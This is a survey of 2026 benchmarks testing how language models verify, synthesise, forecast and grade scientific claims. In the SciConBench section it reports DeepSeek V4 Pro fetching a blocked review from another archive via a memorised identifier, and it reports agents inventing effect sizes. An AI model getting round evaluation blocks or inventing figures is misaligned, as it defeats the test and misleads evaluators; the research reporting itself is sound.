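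Other researchers treat claims that lack evidence as if they had been refuted. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) requires a model to reject any claim that the evidence does not support. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instructs systems to answer "refute" if the papers contradict a claim or if a thorough search finds nothing to support it. Zhan and colleagues call a statement in an agent's report a "fabrication" if none of the documents the agent retrieved supports it, which would include a true statement that the model remembered from training.

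Disproved and untested claims could arguably share a label. Ai and colleagues argue that the burden of proof lies on the claim, and they use "refute" to mean that the evidence does not justify accepting it, which is weaker than saying it is false. A database curator can treat the two kinds of claim alike, since neither belongs in the database. But someone choosing the next experiment needs to distinguish them, and under this rule a claim about an alloy that nobody has cast would get the same label as the disproved claim about LK-99.

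### False claims with a true core

A claim often contains several statements, and some may have better evidence than others. Suppose a table gives the strength of two alloys at three temperatures, and someone writes, "Alloy A was stronger than alloy B at 150 °C, and its lead grew as the temperature rose." One row is enough to check the first half, but checking the second requires calculating the gap in each row and comparing the gaps. Liu and colleagues suspected that models check the most prominent part of a claim and then accept the whole. Existing benchmarks could not reveal this because their false claims usually had the error in the most prominent part, such as a reversed trend or an altered number.

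Liu and colleagues therefore wrote "compositionally infeasible" claims, in which the prominent part is true and the error lies elsewhere. For each one, they had GPT-5-mini build a three-layer graph from a true claim and its source. The bottom layer held five facts taken directly from the source. The middle layer held three relationships, each combining at least two of the facts, and the top layer held three conclusions drawn from the relationships. They then corrupted one relationship or conclusion, for instance by overgeneralising it, and carried the change through the graph to produce a false claim, leaving the five facts correct. People removed claims that were ambiguous or accidentally true, which left about 200 for each of three existing benchmarks based on clinical trial reports, tables and charts.

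All eight commercial models in the study accepted compositionally infeasible claims more often than ordinary false ones. The table shows the share of each kind that five of the models accepted, with ordinary false claims first.

| Model | Trial reports | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6% → 11% | 7% → 9% | 8% → 12% |
| o4-mini | 9% → 23% | 12% → 23% | 12% → 37% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 13% → 26% | 11% → 26% | 13% → 39% |
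| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8% → 14% | 8% → 11% | 5% → 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% → 15% | 10% → 13% | 9% → 14% |

The smallest gaps, of two or three points, could be due to chance, but all 24 comparisons in the study showed a gap in the same direction. The models still rejected most of the false claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did comparatively well partly because it rejected many claims, including true ones. It accepted only 53% of the true claims about charts, compared with 76% for Gemini 3.0 Flash.

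To find the cause, Liu and colleagues gave the models progressively more of the graph. Listing the relevant facts did not consistently help, so the models had probably not overlooked them. Adding the relationships between the facts helped somewhat. Adding the conclusions as well brought scores close to perfect on trial reports and tables, but not on charts. This suggests that the models had more difficulty combining facts than finding them.

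The researchers also told Gemini 3.0 Flash to split each claim into parts, check every part, and reject anything without support. It then rejected more false claims, but also more true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about the same trade-off between accepting false claims and rejecting true ones, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the models differ mainly in how readily they accept a claim.

Prominence may not explain the whole gap. Models also accepted true compound claims more often than the benchmarks' ordinary true claims, so the wording or structure of the compound claims may have made models more likely to accept them, whether true or false. Whatever the cause, a model can misjudge a technical claim that joins a measured result to an unmeasured generalisation, and its success on simpler claims would not reveal this weakness.

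### Claims that experts have settled

A single paper can be wrong, so Ai and colleagues tested whether AI agents could work out the consensus on a claim from the literature as a whole. In October 2026 they published ProClaim-eval, a set of 718 claims from five databases curated by experts. Three of the databases cover molecular biology, one covers planets around other stars, and one, NUBASE, covers the properties of atomic nuclei. A claim counts as supported if the curators accept it and refuted if they have rejected it. Systems could also answer "uncertain".

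On 406 of the biology claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the expert consensus only 60% of the time when it read one reference abstract that experts had chosen, and 52% when it read five abstracts from a search. Both times it answered "refute" too often, because it treated the absence of explicit support as a refutation.

Each NUBASE claim states that a certain nucleus has an isomer, a long-lived excited state, with a given half-life. Of the 85 claims, 77 are true. The other eight describe states that physicists reported and later showed not to exist, such as one in niobium-86 with a half-life of 56.3 seconds. When Ai and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar for the full sentence of each claim, the search engine returned no paper for 83 of the 85. Physicists had measured the 77 real isomers, but a system that concluded from an empty search that no relevant paper existed would have followed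 its instructions and answered "refute".

For the systems that search only once, Ai and colleagues shortened the query to a form such as "Cobalt-52 isomer half-life". The results below reflect that change. The first two columns come from the published scores, and the third is the remainder.

| System on the NUBASE claims | Correct | Uncertain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no search | 5% | 95% | 0% |
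| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no search | 31% | 7% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one search | 13% | 32% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one search | 18% | 2% | 80% |
| Claude Code | 22% | 65% | 13% |
| Codex | 19% | 59% | 22% |
| ProClaim | 52% | 36% | 12% |

Gemini's scores after one search imply that it rejected all eight false claims but accepted only seven of the 77 true ones. Sonnet nearly always answered "uncertain" without a search, so it was almost never wrong, but after one search it was wrong more than half the time. This is partly because the instructions changed. Without a search, the model was to answer "uncertain" if its knowledge was insufficient, whereas with one it was to answer "refute" if a thorough search had found no support. A model that can recognise the limits of its knowledge may therefore answer "refute" because the label definitions require it.

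The benchmark's main score counts only correct answers, so "uncertain" scores the same as a wrong answer. On this score, Sonnet without search did worse than Gemini with search, although Gemini misjudged four claims in five. A system that accepted every NUBASE claim unread would have scored 91%, compared with ProClaim's 52%.

Ai and colleagues' own agent, ProClaim, searches repeatedly and keeps a file of the facts it finds, with the source paper for each and whether the fact supports the claim. A small separate program, which they trained on SciFact-Open, estimates when there is enough evidence. Across all 718 claims, ProClaim agreed with the experts 73% of the time, compared with 68% each for Claude Code and Codex, two general-purpose agents. All three ran on Sonnet 4.6, but ProClaim used considerably more computation.

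The file of facts seems to account for part of the gain. Ai and colleagues tested Sonnet on a sample of 200 claims, giving it different versions of the material ProClaim had gathered. Sonnet agreed with the experts on 77% of the claims when it read the extracted facts, 70% with the full papers where available, and 65% with only the abstracts. A record that links each fact to its source can therefore improve verdicts and also let people check them.

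Every claim in ProClaim-eval is either supported or refuted, so "uncertain" is never the right answer and the benchmark can't show whether a system recognises an untested claim. A system can also be marked correct for answering "refute" about an isomer that physicists have disproved, even if it found nothing about that isomer. Some of the biology claims that experts labelled as refuted were dropped from a database because the supporting paper was retracted, which removes the evidence for a claim without showing that it is false.

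### Writing the conclusion of an expert review

Deciding what the evidence as a whole supports is harder than checking a claim that someone else has written. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder task with SciConBench, a benchmark built from Cochrane reviews. In these reviews, experts collect the studies on a medical question, judge their quality and write a conclusion. Each review's objectives become a question, and the experts' conclusion is the reference answer. SciConBench had 9,214 questions by October 2026.

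An agent with web access could look up the review. To prevent this, Jung and colleagues block the review itself, search results with "Cochrane" in the title, and anything published after the review. They have to keep revising these rules. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro produced a review's identification number from memory and used it to fetch the text from another archive, until the researchers blocked that method.

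A language model splits the agent's answer and the experts' conclusion into single facts, and another model compares the two sets. *Factual precision* is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts. If the review supports five of an answer's ten facts and contradicts one, the answer's precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. *Factual recall* is the share of the experts' facts that appear in the answer. *Factual F1* combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high.

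OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the best score, 0.337, on 268 reviews that appeared after the models' training data ended. It scored 0.508 when it could access the reviews, so a good part of that score came from finding the answer. The researchers also test new models every month for SciConBench's live dashboard. In the September 2026 release, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, while six other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. These scores come from a different set of 185 reviews, so the comparison with 0.337 is only approximate, but it suggests some progress.

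The reviews supported 45% of o3-deep-research's facts and contradicted 6%, and the other 49% were absent from the text that the judge model consulted. An F1 of 0.337 therefore does not mean that two thirds of what the agent wrote was false. Some of the absent facts may be errors, but others may be accurate details from studies that the review's summary left out. Long answers lose precision in this way. GPT-5.1 wrote about 53 facts per question, while the experts' conclusions contained about 11. Jung and colleagues showed that the experts' own conclusions score 0.95, but they did not measure how well a second team's conclusions would score. Judging the facts is also difficult for people. Two doctors agreed on only 69% of the precision labels, about as often as the judge model agreed with each of them.

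More worryingly, with the reviews blocked, 73% of o3-deep-research's answers included at least one claim that the review contradicted. Jung and colleagues read 20 logs of agents at work and found mistakes in drawing conclusions from the evidence in 18, and mistakes in finding or choosing sources in six. Some agents stated that a treatment works when the evidence was "very uncertain", even when they had retrieved the review that contradicted this. Others gave exact effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources.

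The recall score does not capture some of these distinctions. An expert's fact counts as "not supported" if the agent left it out, contradicted it or stated it with the wrong degree of certainty. So an agent loses as much recall for omitting a weak finding as for presenting it as firm, though only the second error misleads the reader about how well the finding has been tested.

### Reading evidence and marking one's own claims

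These benchmarks can show whether a model reads evidence correctly, because experts have already judged each claim against published papers. The results suggest that models are fairly good at matching a simple claim to a relevant passage. They are less reliable when they have to combine several facts, and they often treat a failure to find evidence as evidence against the claim.

Most of these benchmarks give the model someone else's claim, so they cannot show whether it cites sources for its own statements or marks the untested ones. A model that judges evidence well may still leave its own statements unmarked, as GPT-4o did on LaunderBench. In SciConBench the models write their own statements, but the precision score treats a cautious inference that is absent from the review the same as an invented statistic. None of these benchmarks contains claims that experts have confirmed are untested.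 SFBench and Matter-of-Fact come closer, because they ask models to judge claims without seeing the test results.

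## Benchmarks that ask models to judge untested claims

A literature search cannot settle a claim that nobody has tested. Someone who has to act on the claim anyway, for instance by paying for an experiment to test it, must judge it from theory and results on similar cases. Researchers have built several benchmarks for this kind of judgment. Depending on the benchmark, a model must say whether a claimed result is feasible, whether an experiment is well designed, or how an experiment will turn out.

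### Why DARPA wanted claims assessed before a test

The US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sponsors much of this work. DARPA's *SciFy* page gives two main reasons for its Scientific Feasibility programme. Language models can write convincing but false science fast enough to do damage in a crisis such as a pandemic, and false claims about a new technology can hide what a country's military can really do. Checking such a claim often takes deep expertise and a chance to run tests, which analysts rarely have when the technology belongs to a rival. In late 2022, for example, Chinese researchers claimed that the fairly basic quantum computers of the day could hypothetically unlock encrypted messages. According to Scientific American's *DARPA’s AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims*, some experts doubted this, but the claim created fear that China had pulled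 ahead.

*Scientific Feasibility (SciFy)* (2024), a call for proposals from DARPA's Information Innovation Office, asked for systems that break a claim into parts, check each part against the literature, data or simulations, then consider whether the parts would work together. Each system rates the claim from −2 to +2. DARPA compares these ratings with those of experts using *kappa*, a measure of how far raters agree beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. The goal is a kappa of 0.4 for claims in materials science, 0.6 for AI and 0.8 for quantum computing.

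In the first round, the teams had 48 hours to assess a set of materials claims. Scientific American reported in May 2026 that all of them reached "moderate" agreement with the experts, which was DARPA's goal. A member of one team recalled that the experts changed 19% of their assessments because of the AI analysis, though DARPA was still compiling official figures. Only experiments could show whether the systems had found evidence that the experts missed or had persuaded them with arguments that were wrong.

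### New claims written by experts

The first round also produced a public benchmark, *SFBench* (Costello, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026), which contains 197 claims about lithium-ion batteries, aerospace alloys, superconductors and thin-film semiconductors. Ten experts wrote the claims instead of copying them from papers, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. A score of +2 means the expert is 95% confident that the claim is feasible, −2 means the expert is 95% confident that it is infeasible, and 0 means there is no strong argument either way.

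A second expert then rated each claim. Costello and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four steps counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. The first ratings gave a kappa of 0.56. Where one expert leaned towards "feasible" and the other towards "infeasible", the claim's author revised the wording, and sometimes the score, and the second expert rated the claim again. Kappa rose to 0.74. Since the five scores are about equally common in SFBench, this means that two experts' scores typically differ by about one step. Clearer wording accounts for some of the rise, but the claims' authors had also read the second expert's comments by then, so two experts seeing these claims for the first time would probably agree less.

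One claim states that researchers have made alloys of vanadium, iron, cobalt, nickel and platinum that superconduct at temperatures up to 5.18 K, about −268 °C. The alloys are said to have a crystal structure called A15. The expert gave this claim −2 and explained why:

- Iron, cobalt and nickel are all magnetic at that temperature.
- In conventional superconductors, and especially in A15 materials, the current depends on paired electrons, and magnetic fluctuations break the pairs.
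- Magnetic elements make up as much as 80% of the alloy, so superconductivity is very unlikely to survive.

The claim is worded as a finished result, like a working example in a patent, so a reader needs to know some physics to see a reason to doubt it. The expert's verdict is also an extrapolation, since it applies general knowledge about magnetism to this alloy. A model that gives the same verdict has matched an expert's prediction, which an experiment could still prove wrong.

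Costello and colleagues tested three OpenAI models, o1, o3 and GPT-5, without web search. Each newer model agreed with the experts more than the one before, but none agreed with them as much as the experts agreed with each other. The models' scores were fairly consistent across repeated tests, so random variation does not explain the gap. The instructions also asked for links to sources in every explanation, although the models could not look anything up. The feasibility score does not depend on whether those links are real, so a model could score well with invented sources.

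The experts found it much easier to write challenging infeasible claims than challenging feasible ones. For example, they could take a known alloy, raise the share of one element until the structure changed and the metal became brittle, and claim that someone had used it for a job that requires bending. Other experts readily agreed that this would fail. New feasible claims tended to be either obvious or impossible to agree on without an experiment. A benchmark that requires experts to agree therefore leaves out many of the claims that only a test could settle. These are the claims for which readers most need to know whether anyone has run a test.

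### Published results treated as unknown

In *MATTER-OF-FACT*, Jansen, Hassan and Wang (2025) used a language model to write pairs of claims from 500 materials-science papers. In each pair, the paper supported one claim and the other was false or infeasible. This produced about 8,400 claims, each labelled "feasible" or "infeasible". Each claim also has a knowledge cutoff, the date its source paper first appeared. A system may use only information from before that date, so tested claims can stand in for untested ones.

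The date rule can keep later papers out of a search, but it cannot remove what a model learned in training. Jansen and colleagues therefore compared accuracy on claims from papers published before and after each model's training data ended. The difference was about one percentage point, so memory of the papers probably helped little.

Claude Sonnet 3.7, given 20 solved examples in its instructions, had the highest accuracy at 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 71% and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 68%. All three did worse on claims about specific quantities than on qualitative ones. o4-mini's accuracy rose to 90% when it could also read papers published after the cutoff date, and to 96% when it had the source paper. Most of its errors therefore came from not having the result rather than from misunderstanding the claim.

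Searching earlier papers made the two stronger models, Claude and o4-mini, more sceptical but no more accurate. Without a search, Claude accepted 87% of the feasible claims and rejected 56% of the infeasible ones. After a search, it accepted 64% and rejected 77%. The results for o4-mini changed in the same direction.

Jansen and colleagues use a hypothetical research system, in which only 1% of ideas are true, to show that even a modest filter could save money. Suppose the system has 10,000 ideas, and a model accepts 60% of the true ones and about 20% of the false ones. The laboratory would run about 2,000 experiments instead of 10,000 and find 60 of the 100 true ideas. But 97% of the accepted ideas would still be false, so the laboratory would need to test each one before relying on it.

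The labels are less certain than those of SFBench because a language model made them. One materials scientist checked 100 claims against their source papers and agreed with 93 labels, then with 99 after seeing the model's explanations. Costello and colleagues object that this person was a generalist, not a specialist in each subfield. The label "infeasible" also covers false claims that don't describe anything someone might try and fail to achieve. One such claim is that heat treatment cannot reduce retained austenite, a component of stainless steel, below 15%. The source paper reports less than 5%.

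### Describing an experiment without its result

Mohammadi and colleagues used 615 claims to test what kind of evidence helps a model judge feasibility. A language model extracted up to ten experiments and up to five outcomes from each source paper. The tested models were then given the claim alone, the claim with the experiments, the claim with the outcomes, or the claim with both. The table shows their accuracy on claims from Matter-of-Fact. Accuracy varied by about three to five points between runs.

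| Model | Claim alone | With experiments | With outcomes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 70% | 66% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 53% | 66% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 57% | 66% | 65% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65% | 57% | 66% | 66% |

Descriptions of experiments made four of the five models less accurate. When the researchers removed half of the experiments at random, all five did worse than with the full set, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 48%. Removing half of the outcomes did much less harm, and four models scored slightly higher.

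Results on a second set of statements suggest why the experiments misled the models. Published papers supported every statement in this set, so "feasible" was always the right answer. The same four models were more accurate on this set when they read the experiments, and GPT-4o rose from 79% to 98%. The simplest explanation for both results is that reading a description of an experiment made these models more likely to answer "feasible", whether or not the claim was feasible. Many prophetic examples in patents are descriptions of this kind. GPT-5.1 scored about the same with and without the experiments on both sets, so newer models may be less prone to this error.

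The study gives weaker support for the idea that outcomes help. Adding outcomes to the claim raised accuracy by one to four points for three models and lowered it slightly for the other two. All five models did a little worse with the outcomes on the Matthews correlation coefficient, a score that accounts for both false positives and false negatives. This is odd, because o4-mini had reached 96% on Matter-of-Fact when it could read the whole source paper. The short summaries of outcomes may have left out the details needed to judge the claim. The models also had to choose "feasible" or "infeasible" even when the evidence was insufficient, and could express uncertainty only in the explanation.

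### Approving experiments that cannot test their hypothesis

Before running an experiment, a researcher also has to ask whether it is *sound*, meaning that it could properly test its hypothesis. Comparing a new method with a badly chosen alternative, for instance, would not show whether the method is good. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,099 machine learning proposals to test whether models can spot such problems in advance.

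The proposals come from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, between 2022 and 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments from each paper and left out the results. Ho and colleagues labelled a proposal "high soundness" if the conference's reviewers had given the paper an average soundness score of at least 3, and "low soundness" if the average was at most 2. This gave 641 high-soundness and 458 low-soundness proposals. They dropped papers with scores in between or with reviewers who disagreed strongly.

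Twelve models then judged the proposals with two prompts. The standard prompt asked for a structured assessment, while the strict prompt told the model to answer "low soundness" unless the idea and the experiments were clearly strong. Each cell of the table gives the figure for the standard prompt first, then the figure for the strict one.

| Model | Weak proposals approved | Sound proposals approved |
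|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0% → 60.7% | 99.4% → 76.1% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 86.2% → 49.7% | 84.6% → 47.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.4% → 16.2% | 92.5% → 32.4% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 73.4% → 4.4% | 90.6% → 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% → 12.9% | 98.9% → 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 49.3% → 0.0% | 76.6% → 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% → 0.0% | 74.6% → 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.2% → 26.6% | 98.4% → 55.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.3% → 23.6% | 98.1% → 60.4% |
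| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% → 10.9% | 96.1% → 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% → 5.6% | 94.8% → 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% → 27.8% | 97.2% → 66.4% |
| Average | 74.0% → 19.9% | 91.8% → 36.2% |

With the standard prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the weak proposals on average. The strict prompt cut this to 19.9%, but it also cut the share of sound proposals that the models recognised from 91.8% to 36.2%.

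The models separated sound proposals from weak ones about as poorly with the strict prompt as with the standard one. If a model scored each proposal and approved those above a threshold, a stricter prompt would raise the threshold, and the model would reject more proposals of both kinds. Better judgment would move the scores of sound and weak proposals further apart, so the model could reject more weak proposals without losing sound ones. The gap between the two approval rates is a rough measure of this separation, and a model that approved proposals at random would have a gap of zero at any threshold. The average gap was 17.8 points with the standard prompt and 16.3 with the strict one.

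The prompt also affects how models compare. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 looks much more discerning than Claude Opus 4.6, with a gap of 39 points to Claude's 25. With the strict prompt, Claude's gap also reaches 39 points. The two models may judge proposals about equally well and differ mainly in how readily they approve them. A laboratory could choose a prompt to suit its model, but it would need to test the prompt on proposals with known answers, because the strict prompt that helped Claude made GPT-5.4 reject everything.

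Ho and colleagues tested several other explanations for the false approvals. Hiding method names, to make famous papers harder to recognise, changed the results by about one point. ScholarEval, which searches the literature before scoring an idea, still approved 65.7% of the weak proposals and only 73.3% of the sound ones at its best threshold. The models can detect gross errors. When the researchers inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%, though it was much less sensitive to subtler flaws.

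### How far to trust the reviewers' scores

The conference's reviewers had read the complete papers, including the results, while the models were given only the plans. A reviewer may have given a low score because the results were unconvincing or because the team had carried out a good plan badly. Neither problem could be seen in the plan, so some of the "false approvals" may be reasonable judgments of it.

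To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and planned experiments alone. With the standard prompt, the models approved 64.8% of the proposals these experts judged unsound, and 65.3% of those in the same set that were unsound according to the reviewers' scores. The models' tendency to approve too much therefore does not depend on the reviewers having seen the results.

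Individual labels are less reliable than this overall pattern. The published percentages imply that the experts called 241 of the 327 proposals unsound, the reviewers' scores marked 208 as weak, and the two judgments matched on 260. This gives a kappa of about 0.53, after Ho and colleagues had already removed the papers on which reviewers disagreed most. Only one expert judged each proposal, so the study can't show how often two experts would agree or how well a person would do on the benchmark. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that some flaws appear only when someone runs the experiment. Studies that carried out AI-written ideas therefore provide a separate source of evidence.

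### Predicting what scientists will find

Another way to test judgment is to ask a model for a forecast and compare it with what happened. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions. The yes-or-no questions ask whether someone will obtain a certain result by a certain date. The researchers altered the result in some of these so that the right answer was "no". The multiple-choice questions ask which of four approaches will make an advance possible.

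Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek R1 on advances that came after each model's training data ended. GPT-5.4 chose the right approach 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions it scored 49.1%, and the other five models scored between 45% and 53%. Always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time, but this comparison is rough because the researchers adjusted the models' scores for a general bias towards "yes" or "no".

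In a multiple-choice question, one of the approaches works, so the model only has to find the most plausible one. Plausibility helps less with a yes-or-no question, because the approach may not work and the altered results are plausible too. A model may therefore explain convincingly how a new alloy could be made stronger, yet do no better than chance at predicting whether it will be.

The models were also overconfident. On the yes-or-no questions, the average difference between their stated confidence and their accuracy ranged from 16 to 31 percentage points. On multiple choice, it was only two to three points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4. How far a model's confidence can be trusted may therefore depend on the kind of question, even when the questions are about the same advance.

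When asked to predict dates, the models usually gave ones that were too late. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents that operate computers, was 79.6%, and the researchers asked the models when a system would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached it in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

The near-chance scores partly reflect how Wu and colleagues made the questions. Most narrow predictions do not come true by a given date, so a careful forecaster would usually doubt them, but these questions come from advances that did happen. An altered result counts as "no" because the paper did not report it, even though another team may have obtained it. GPT-5.4 also scored about 50% on advances from before its training data ended, so uncertainty about the future cannot fully explain the scores.

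Still, people did better than GPT-4o on yes-or-no questions about 100 advances in AI. Given the same background material, human participants answered 73.0% correctly and GPT-4o answered 52.5%. Many of the events had already happened when the participants answered, and the researchers relied on them to skip any they recognised. The comparison also does not show how people would do against a current model.

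### Knowing which results need an experiment

A model that cannot predict a result could still be useful if it recognised that only an experiment would settle the question. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise this, using 405 physics, chemistry and biology experiments from papers published after March 2025. Experts and 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, read how each experiment was set up, predicted its outcome, and rated how predictable the outcome was without running the experiment.

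The models predicted between 14% and 26% of the outcomes correctly, and the experts about 20%. But the experts were much better at judging which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. An engineer could use the experts' ratings to decide which experiments to skip, but the models' ratings would be almost no help.

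Judging whether a result is hard to predict is closer to judging evidential status than scoring feasibility is, because it concerns whether an inference can stand in for a test. Someone who knows that a result is hard to predict has a reason to write "nobody has tried this" next to a guess. The models in this study mostly didn't know which results were hard to predict, even when their guesses were as good as the experts'.

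Models can learn, to some extent, to forecast which research ideas will work better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success* used published benchmark results to build 11,488 pairs of research ideas and identify which idea in each pair performed better.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that, after training on these pairs, models with 8 billion weights, small by current standards, picked the winner more often than the leading general models. Choosing the better of two ideas is easier than deciding whether either will work, but the result suggests that general models do not yet make full use of patterns in past research.

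### Results on newer models

The newest models in the studies above are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and companies have since released several stronger generations. The closest evidence on these later models is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested 20 models on a related skill in October 2026. In each of eight machine-learning tasks, a model designs an experiment, a separate AI agent runs it and reports the result, and the model then designs the next one. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions.

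Claude Opus 5.5 did best, typically needing less than half the computing time of the best human expert to reach the same score. With only eight tasks, though, the true advantage could be anywhere from slight to more than fourfold. The leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so SoundnessBench results for early 2026 models may already be out of date.

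TasteVal does not show how much those results would change, because a model sees the outcome of each experiment before it plans the next. It can start with a poor idea, learn from the failure and still outperform the experts. A model judging an untested claim does not get that feedback.

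## Whether models state how strong the evidence is

A model that cannot predict an experiment's result might still be able to tell a reader how much evidence already supports a claim. Medicine is a convenient field for testing this because expert panels publish ratings of the evidence behind their recommendations. One large study compared such ratings with language models' own. Other studies examined whether models keep an author's caution when they summarise or rewrite a finding, and how they respond to words such as "believe" and "might".

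### What an evidence grade measures

An *evidence grade* rates how strongly a body of studies supports a claim. GRADE, a widely used system, has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, starts at "high", and reviewers lower the grade if the trials were badly run or too small, or if their results were inconsistent. Evidence from observational studies, which follow people without assigning their treatment, usually starts at "low".

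Even a claim that experts firmly endorse can be false. In the 1990s many doctors recommended hormone therapy after the menopause to protect women from heart disease, because women who took hormones had fewer heart attacks in observational studies. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, found that a common combination of hormones raised the risk. In the 1980s doctors gave many heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. In 1989 researchers running a trial stopped giving patients two of these drugs because more patients died on them than on a placebo.

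A weakly supported claim can also be true, since a small or careless trial may happen to get the right answer. A low grade doesn't mean that a claim is untested, because a finding from a single poor trial may deserve only "very low".

### Stated grades no better than chance

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, collected 45,134 clinical claims from six public sources and placed 20,611 of them on a four-level scale like GRADE's. In June 2026 he tested 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 0.6 to 70 billion weights. They included general models, medical models and models trained to reason before answering.

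Tayebi Arasteh asked each model to grade the claims, with either no examples or eight solved ones. He also tested whether the grade could be predicted from the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent each token in a claim. A linear classifier multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and converts the totals into a probability for each grade. He trained one classifier per model on 14,425 graded claims and tested it on 3,093 others, without changing the language model.

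The classifiers recovered some information about the grade from every model, with a median AUROC of 71.8. AUROC is the chance, in per cent, that a classifier ranks a random claim with a given grade above a random claim without it, so guessing gives 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100. The models' stated grades were no more accurate than guesses, and 25 to 27 percentage points less accurate than the classifiers. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means that a method ordered the claims the same way as the reference grades, and 0 means that the two orders were unrelated.

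| Method | Correct grades (median) | Rank correlation (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on activations | 47% | 0.34 |
| Model's stated grade, no examples | 22% | −0.03 |
| Model's stated grade, eight examples | 22% | 0.08 |
| Random guessing | 25% | 0 |
| Answering "low" every time | 49% | None |

The last row follows from the test set, in which 1,501 of the 3,093 claims are graded "low". This makes the gap in accuracy less impressive, because a system that always answered "low" would have been right slightly more often than the median classifier. The classifiers could learn from thousands of examples that "low" was the most common grade. The models saw at most eight examples, two for each grade, so they couldn't learn this from them. Tayebi Arasteh also excluded any model that gave the same grade more than 80% of the time. The rank correlations are better evidence that the stated grades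 were uninformative, since a model can't raise its correlation by favouring the most common grade.

The reference grades are a poor guide to what a model should have answered. About 96% of the graded claims are findings of single trials, which Tayebi Arasteh sorted into "moderate", "low" and "very low" by risk-of-bias score. The models had only a sentence stating the finding, with no description of how the researchers ran the trial. A sensible grader with only that sentence might use everything they knew about the treatment and answer "high" for a well-established drug. That answer would count as wrong if the sentence came from a badly run trial.

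The highest and lowest labels have other problems. Of the 513 claims graded "high", 396 are false, and nearly all of these are practices that a trial later overturned. Tayebi Arasteh gave them the grade they appeared to have before the trial, but as the hormone case shows, doctors can strongly recommend a practice on evidence that GRADE would rate as low. The "very low" label includes services that the US Preventive Services Task Force grades D, which means it is at least moderately certain that the service has no net benefit or does more harm than good. A disproved claim therefore shares a label with one that lacks evidence, as in some of the claim-checking benchmarks.

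### What the classifiers had picked up

Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models contain information about the strength of evidence that their output does not express. His own checks show that the wording of the claims predicts this strength better than the models' activations do. A simple classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim reached an AUROC of 78.9, higher than any of the 22 classifiers trained on activations. Combining the wording with the activations gave worse results than the wording alone. Wording could predict the grade if, for example, trials in one branch of medicine tend to be better run than trials in another, or if strong and weak claims come from sources with different writing styles.

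The signal also did not generalise to new material. When Tayebi Arasteh trained classifiers on claims from two grading systems and tested them on a third, their AUROC fell to 52.0, close to chance. On clinical topics left out of training, the median AUROC was 58.0, and scores ranged from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease. The highest scores were on topics whose claims came from a single source, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the source.

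Larger models did no better. In the Qwen3 family, AUROC was 75.7 for the smallest model (0.6 billion weights), 70.4 for the 14-billion-weight model and 72.5 for the 32-billion-weight model. The reasoning models scored about two points below the others. An ability to judge evidence ought to improve as models become more capable, so these results suggest that the classifiers were detecting something else. In another experiment, Tayebi Arasteh shifted the activations of six models in the direction associated with stronger evidence. This changed the certainty the models expressed no more than a shift in a random direction did.

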